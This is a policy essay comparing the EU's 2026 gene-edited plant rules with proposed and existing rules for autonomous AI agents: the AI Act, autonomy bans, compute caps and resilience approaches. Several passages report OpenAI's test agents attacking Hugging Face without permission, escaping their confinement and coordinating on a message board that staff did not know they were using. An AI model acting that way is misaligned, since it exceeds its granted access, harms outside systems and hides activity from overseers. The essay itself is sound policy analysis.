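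The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories. Category 1 plants are fully exempt from the GMO rules because in principle they could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. An edited plant qualifies if each insertion or replacement is no longer than 20 letters of DNA, with no limit on the length of deletions. Any stretch that codes for a protein may contain at most three such changes. Breeders may also insert longer pieces if the DNA comes from plants that conventional breeders could have crossed with the crop and doesn't interrupt one of the crop's own genes in a new way. The total may not exceed 20 changes for each copy of the plant's genome, so bread wheat, which has six copies, can have up to 120.

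Plants that fail these tests are in category 2 and still need a risk assessment and a licence, though officials can adjust the data they require. Edited plants that tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide also need both, however small the change. Crops with genes from unrelated species, such as 1507 maize, stay under the old rules.

| Crop | Method | Treatment under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
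| Wheat resistant to mildew, with six small deletions | Gene editing | Category 1: a check of its status, then the rules for ordinary wheat |
| Wheat that tolerates a weedkiller | Gene editing | Category 2: assessment and licence |
| Wheat that tolerates the same weedkiller | Radiation or crossing | No GMO licence |
| 1507 maize | Gene from a bacterium | Old GMO rules |

Breeders must have category 1 status confirmed before a field trial or sale. A public database will list the plants. Seed bags will carry a label, but the food will not. Organic farmers are not allowed to use these plants.

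Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to the EU's GMO rules in three decades. According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, so in December 2026 an edited tomato in Europe is still legally a GMO. The Commission still has to adopt the detailed procedures.

The law also faces challenges in court. Slovakia, one of six countries that voted against it in the Council of the European Union, has sued to annul it. SAFE (2026), a consumer group that supports the suit, says Slovakia relies on the 2018 ruling that all such plants are GMOs. This seems a weak reason to annul the law, since the court was interpreting a directive that legislators are free to change. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the EU's courts registered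 a second case, from German organic breeders and others. Neither suit suspends the law by itself, and such cases usually take more than a year.

Critics also object on scientific grounds. In taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen*, the lawyer Gerd Winter, who drafted a complaint for companies and farming associations, argues that counting changes is misleading because a small change can greatly alter how a plant works. Testbiotech's *Carte blanche for a disruptive technology?* (2026) calls the limit of 20 arbitrary and estimates that over 90 per cent of edited plants could avoid environmental assessment.

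EFSA had examined the draft criteria and found that plants with changes of these types and numbers arise by spontaneous mutation. This answers the charge that the criteria are arbitrary fairly well, but it doesn't show that every such plant is harmless, because twenty changes that each occur in nature may never have occurred together. A better defence of the criteria is that plants bred with radiation may also carry new combinations of changes, and Europeans have eaten those plants for decades without requiring them to be licensed.

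### Method, product and the trigger for AI

Any licensing system needs a trigger, the property that brings a product under the rules. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* describes the reform as a move from regulating how a breeder makes a plant to regulating what the plant is like. The move is only partial, because the two weedkiller-tolerant wheats in the table could have identical DNA and cause identical harm if farmers sprayed too much, yet only one needs a licence. According to the law's preamble, the harm can arise "regardless of the breeding technique".

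Breakthrough Journal's *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulation* (2026) calls for going further and treating all modified crops like conventional ones. But regulation triggered by a plant's traits need not be lax. Canada requires a safety assessment for plants with novel traits no matter how breeders produce them, so even a conventionally bred plant can need approval.

For AI, the obvious candidates are "agent" and "general-purpose". Both have the weakness of the European definition, as some of the systems discussed earlier show:

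| System | Covered as an agent? | Covered as general-purpose? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemist's laboratory robot | Yes | No | Wasted reagents |
| Model that proposes toxic molecules | No | No | Deliberate misuse |
| Chat model used for advice | No | Yes | Misuse and bad advice |
| Specialist hacking agent | Yes | No | Attacks on outside computers |
| Generalist agent | Yes | Yes | Loss of control |

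"Agent" is the better term for addressing loss of control, because it covers the hacking agent and excludes systems that only answer. But it also covers a harmless robot, and a developer could avoid the label by selling a model without the scaffold and letting customers add one. "General-purpose" is harder to avoid, because the developer determines a model's breadth during training, but it doesn't distinguish systems that can act from those that only answer. Neither term covers the system that generated toxic molecules.

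A rule based on traits would depend on what a system can do without approval and how far a failure could spread. Officials might demand evidence of safety for any system that can run code on other people's computers or spend large sums, if it is also skilled enough to get around its restrictions. This would exempt the robot but cover the hacking agent. Models that can design poisons or pathogens would need a separate trigger, much like the one for insecticidal plants.

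Traits are harder to check in software than in wheat. Customers can give an agent new tools after buying it, so some of the duty would have to fall on them. Officials can't measure a model's skills before it exists, but they can find out how much computing power a company plans to use. A crude trigger such as generality or computing power therefore makes sense for early notice and a quick check, with the full licence reserved for systems with dangerous traits. The European reform works roughly this way. The breeding method leads to a quick check, and the plant's traits help decide whether a full assessment follows.

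Europe's rules for crops cover field trials as well as sales. If AI companies had needed a licence only before selling an agent, that requirement would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

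## Proposals and laws that would limit autonomous general systems

The European Union's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI and the companies that make general-purpose models, but it doesn't ban building generalist agents. Researchers and campaigners have proposed stricter limits, from a ban on one level of autonomy to a ban on any machine that outperforms people at nearly everything.

### A ban on the highest level of autonomy

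Mitchell and colleagues propose the narrowest ban. They would rule out only the highest of their five levels of autonomy, at which a system can write and run its own code beyond limits people have set in advance.

Their main reason is that the same mistake can do more harm at each level. Suppose the chemist's model is wrong about the temperature at which a solvent catches fire. At the lowest level, it prints the wrong figure, and she may notice. At the second, it skips the branch of the program that contains the fire check. At the third, it sets the heater too high. At the fourth, it also decides what happens next, so it could plan ten more experiments around a ruined result. At the top level, it could write a new program that ignores the heater's safety limit.

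Mitchell and colleagues find that risks to privacy and security also grow with autonomy. Up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could open a connection nobody foresaw. Steps that are safe on their own can do harm in combination. Users also tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong.

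They accept semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. The chemist's robot would qualify. The balance of benefit and risk still depends on the task and on what the people involved actually do.

Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human control when a mistake would be irreversible and people have independent information. But someone who approves an agent's purchases often knows only what the agent has told her.

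Mitchell and colleagues also say they found no clear benefit of full autonomy. That is hard to reconcile with their own analysis, in which agents can become more helpful and efficient with more autonomy.

It is also unclear where the top level begins. Programming agents already write and run code routinely. If a developer confines one to a closed part of a computer, it presumably stays within limits that people have set, but OpenAI had also confined its agents before they attacked Hugging Face. The rule therefore depends on whether the limits hold, and Mitchell and colleagues ask researchers to develop ways to verify this. Their proposal is a position paper, so nobody enforces it.

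A less restrictive approach allows agents at every level but manages them carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes ten principles for doing so, drawn partly from leading developers' practices. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent gets only the permissions its task needs, so the chemist's agent could read a supplier's emails but not pay invoices. Other principles require that people can trace what an agent did and interrupt it. The principles are voluntary, and some are much easier to follow than others. How to apply them to groups of interacting agents is still being researched. The Singapore Consensus also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. That is a reason to make at least some of the principles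 compulsory.

### Uses that require human oversight

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates systems mainly by their purpose. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its maker intends it for a listed sensitive purpose, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who receives essential services.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent that rejects applicants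 by itself would need more oversight than a program that only ranks them.

Under the EU AI Act, autonomy affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but it doesn't make a system high-risk. The Act defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy" and sets no special duties for the most autonomous ones. The law firm Steptoe explains in *AI Agents Navigating Emerging Risks and Compliance Challenges Under EU Law* that the EU has no rules specifically for agents, which come under several overlapping laws.

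Human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk either, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a manager makes every decision, while an agent that spends a company's money unsupervised may not be high-risk. The draft guidelines also treat several linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company can't avoid the rules by dividing the work among them.

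The chemist's laboratory agent would probably not count as high-risk. Drug discovery isn't on the list of sensitive purposes, and the law exempts AI built solely for scientific research.

A list of purposes can also include too much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that tasks within one field can differ more in risk than the fields themselves do. An insurer, for example, might use AI to reject claims or just to read scanned forms. The European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the law may instead cover too little, because its definition of an AI system may not capture what agents do autonomously (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*).

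For agents that do count as high-risk, the rules could be very strict. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the law's requirements if its behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace. If that is right, the law would in effect keep such agents out of hiring, though not out of most other work.

National authorities will enforce these duties, which the EU postponed in 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

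### Duties that come with generality

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately, whatever people use them for. Their makers must document how they built each model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright compliance policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

Stricter duties apply to models that could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the number of operations is

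6 × parameters × pieces of text

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and each piece of text is a word or part of one. A model with 200 billion parameters that learned from 10 trillion pieces would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold. A model half that size, trained on the same text, would fall below it.

Developers above the threshold must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the large-scale risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model, based on many factors that include the model's autonomy and access to tools. Autonomy is not considered anywhere else in deciding who has extra duties.

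Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes loss of control among the risks they must assess. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must decide who oversees its risks, who manages them, who helps monitor them, and who checks that the arrangements work. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Such arrangements might have helped at OpenAI, where the staff who repaired the agents' message board in July 2026 didn't know how much the agents had been using it.

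The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. Uuk, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, also describes an open letter asking EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from official tests of the models to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about their test results and computing power, because the strictest duties currently depend on what companies declare about themselves.

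The duty to report incidents has gaps too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* uses the attack on Hugging Face to argue that regulators must interpret the duty according to its purpose, or similar incidents could go unreported. For example, the law's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market, and a research model carried out most of that attack.

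### Aguirre's limits on computing power

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Since officials can hardly measure those properties before a system exists, he relies mainly on limits to computing power. He would ban any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the European threshold, and any system that runs at more than 10²⁰ operations a second.

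The second cap is meant for very large or very fast systems. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two trillion operations to write one piece of text. At 100 pieces a second, one copy uses 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 500,000 copies would have to work as one system to reach the cap. The cap would not restrict the chemist's agent, nor would it have restricted the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before and during the attack on Hugging Face, if their models were anywhere near that size.

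Governments would enforce the caps by making companies account for their computing power and obtain licences for large amounts of it. Keep The Future Human also calls for security mechanisms built into the chips. The caps would need an international agreement, above all between the United States and China.

Aguirre also proposes strict liability for systems that are strong in all three properties, so a victim wouldn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover the whole loss from any one of the companies responsible. If an agent did £10 million of damage and the small firm that deployed it could pay only £1 million, the developer would owe the other £9 million. Systems that clearly lack one of the properties would be exempt from this stricter liability, which would give developers a reason to build tools. But no company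 could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so liability works best for harms much smaller than the one Aguirre fears most.

Within these limits, companies could still build narrow systems, general systems that only answer questions, and general systems no more capable than people. They could also combine AI components with ordinary software, as long as people could follow what the whole system was doing. A system with some autonomy would need a guarantee, by which Aguirre means a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers already calculate such probabilities for other dangerous machinery. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that people can always shut the system down. Programmers can prove such things only for fairly short programs, so for now this standard would exclude more systems than Aguirre might want.

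He would also restrict the public release of powerful models, because users can usually remove their safeguards. No government has adopted his caps.

### A ban on superintelligence, and calls for a slower pace

The Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Signatories included Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as people outside the field with very different politics.

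The statement defines superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The definition doesn't mention agency, so taken literally the ban would cover a superhuman version of Bengio's Scientist AI, even though it would have no goals. The ban would allow every system on sale in 2025. The statement doesn't name anyone to enforce the ban or decide when scientists have reached a consensus. Perhaps that helped so many different people agree to it, but a government would have to settle both points before writing a law.

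In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development instead. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), from the news agency ANI, lists the three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

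Amodei's plan would affect every frontier model but forbid none. The first step is useful even if only one company takes it. The second requires rivals to trust one another, and companies that agree to slow down might also need protection from competition law.

Governments have made little progress on the third. According to Uuk, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement in November 2026, after the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expects an agreement to take time. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter's signatories want the EU to support.

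### One chat model under each rule

Suppose a developer trains a chat model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it as a general adviser. In January 2028, the chemist's employer connects the model, unchanged, to the laboratory robot, an email account and a budget of £50,000, so it can now act.

| Rule | Does it apply when the developer trains or sells the model? | Does it apply when the employer connects the tools? |
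|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues' ban | No | Only if the agent can write and run code beyond set limits |
| AI Act, general-purpose duties | Yes, including the stricter ones | No new duties |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Only if the developer presents it as suitable for high-risk uses | Only for a listed purpose, such as hiring |
| Aguirre's computing caps | No | No |
| Aguirre's liability | Probably not | Yes, if the agent is now strong in all three properties and does harm |
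| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | No |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside evaluators might examine the model | No |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models stay with the developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a customer who modifies a model normally takes on such duties only by retraining it with more than a third of the original computing power. Connecting a model to a robot requires no retraining, so a customer who does this would not normally take on these duties.

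The result changes if the personnel department connects the same model to a file of job applications and asks it to choose whom to interview. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) warns that an organisation that creates an agent for such a purpose can become its legal provider, with all the duties of a manufacturer. The employer would have to assess the risks, write technical documentation and register the system before using it. The same can happen gradually, as in the example in AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* of a document summariser that becomes a different use case once someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants.

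The developer could have these duties even earlier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything, unless the maker consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The guidelines are still a draft and wouldn't bind the courts, but they would give sellers of general chat models a strong reason to state clearly what the models are not for.

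None of the rules applies just because somebody has given a capable model the means to act. Aguirre's liability proposal comes closest, but the employer would pay only after something had gone wrong. This gap is the most serious practical weakness of rules that apply to models, because adding a scaffold takes an afternoon and can be done anywhere.

One remedy is to test a model with tools before selling it. The Code of Practice already expects developers to evaluate their models with the kind of scaffold users are likely to add. But a developer can't foresee every tool, so a rule triggered by what a system can do would also have to apply to whoever connects the tools.

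### Rivals, falling costs and the price of waiting

Computing power is a crude measure of danger. The model that proposed thousands of toxic molecules was tiny by these standards, and a scaffold can make a model much more dangerous without further training. This crudeness matters more for a ban like Aguirre's than for a threshold that leads to tests and reports, like the AI Act's.

A fixed cap also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about 290 days, which would be hard to hide. If better methods then cut the computing needed for the same ability by two-thirds every year, after four years about 1,200 chips could train an equally capable system in the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions would have to become more and more draconian to keep up.

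Officials could lower the cap as methods improve. The European Commission (2025) notes that it can already change the AI Act's threshold. But a lower cap would cover more companies and universities, so the objection about enforcement remains. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* warns that such controls would give governments extraordinary power over information and private business, and that the best-connected companies would benefit.

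A country that restricts its own AI systems could also fall behind. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that Western countries must not slow their defences while adversaries speed up their means of attack. Aguirre answers that a race between the United States and China would decide only which country an uncontrollable superintelligence takes over first. He wants the American government to instead fund secure software and verifiable off-switches on the scale of the Apollo programme.

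His answer is convincing if neither country could control the machine. If one of them could, building it first would bring an enormous advantage, and each government has an incentive to believe that it would be the one in control. Limits that still allow defensive work are easier to justify against this objection. A ban on generalist agents above a certain level of ability, for example, wouldn't stop a country from using narrow programs to find weaknesses in its own power grid.

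Aguirre argues that rushing to build superintelligence is riskier than waiting until it can be built safely, because a disaster can't be undone, whereas almost everyone still gets the benefits after a delay. This holds for humanity as a whole, but the people who die during the delay get none of the benefits, and Bostrom's calculations are about them. Aguirre's argument is stronger for a wait of five years than for one of fifty.

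### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should concentrate on making society better able to withstand harm from AI, wherever it comes from. They recommend early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, incident reporting, and help for defenders who want to use AI. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes requiring licences to build powerful models and banning their release for download.

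Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread through the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and released fixes faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Programs that find weaknesses at a scale no human can match have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

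They also think restrictions create dangers. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will affect them all. A country that relies on keeping a technology scarce will be badly prepared when it leaks.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan consider a government measure extraordinary, and therefore harder to justify, if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. Aguirre's caps would meet the first criterion and partly meet the second, although a legislature could pass them in the normal way. The AI Act's oversight rules would be much less extraordinary by these criteria.

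By one estimate, restrictions can keep a dangerous ability scarce for only a few months, because models that anyone can download are close behind the best private ones. The Singapore Consensus puts the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A year could be long enough to repair much vulnerable software, so a temporary restriction can be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

The case for resilience is strongest for misuse and weakest for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could establish this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, pending better measurements. They also expect companies to give AI important powers only after it has proved itself in less important work. For example, a robot that stole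 paper clips because its owner wanted them quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

OpenAI's agents are a problem for this argument because they gained access to Hugging Face without permission, during a test meant to establish what they could do. But the incident also supports the case for resilience, since Hugging Face noticed them and cut them off before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

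Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their measures, such as encouraging the open release of models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course. But a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so open release may be impossible to reverse.

Most of their other recommendations are compatible with limits on agents. In 2026, the Singapore Consensus added societal resilience to its research priorities, which already included assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

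### Acemoglu's case for advisers

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, prefers AI advisers to autonomous agents, for reasons largely unrelated to catastrophe. He argues in the Gulf Times that people learn and find purpose by making their own decisions. He also expects autonomous agents to replace more workers than AI advisers would, which would make it harder to share prosperity widely.

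Acemoglu's most original argument is about bargaining. Suppose a compound costs a supplier £60 to make and is worth £100 to the chemist's company. Two people might settle on £80, and each side would gain £20. Now suppose the company uses an agent that never offers more than £61. If the supplier has no other customer, it may give in and gain only £1. If the supplier then gets an agent that never accepts less than £99, there is no sale, and the two sides lose the £40 they could have shared. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and both die if neither swerves.

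People are seldom so stubborn, partly because they care about their reputations and partly because few have the nerve. An adviser might also recommend offering £61 and no more, but a person would decide whether to do it.

The argument is less persuasive where suppliers have many other customers. Companies could also instruct their agents to accept a reasonable compromise, and a manager who always follows her adviser's recommendations would produce the same deadlock. Even so, Acemoglu identifies a harm that better containment wouldn't prevent, because both agents in the example do exactly what their owners want.
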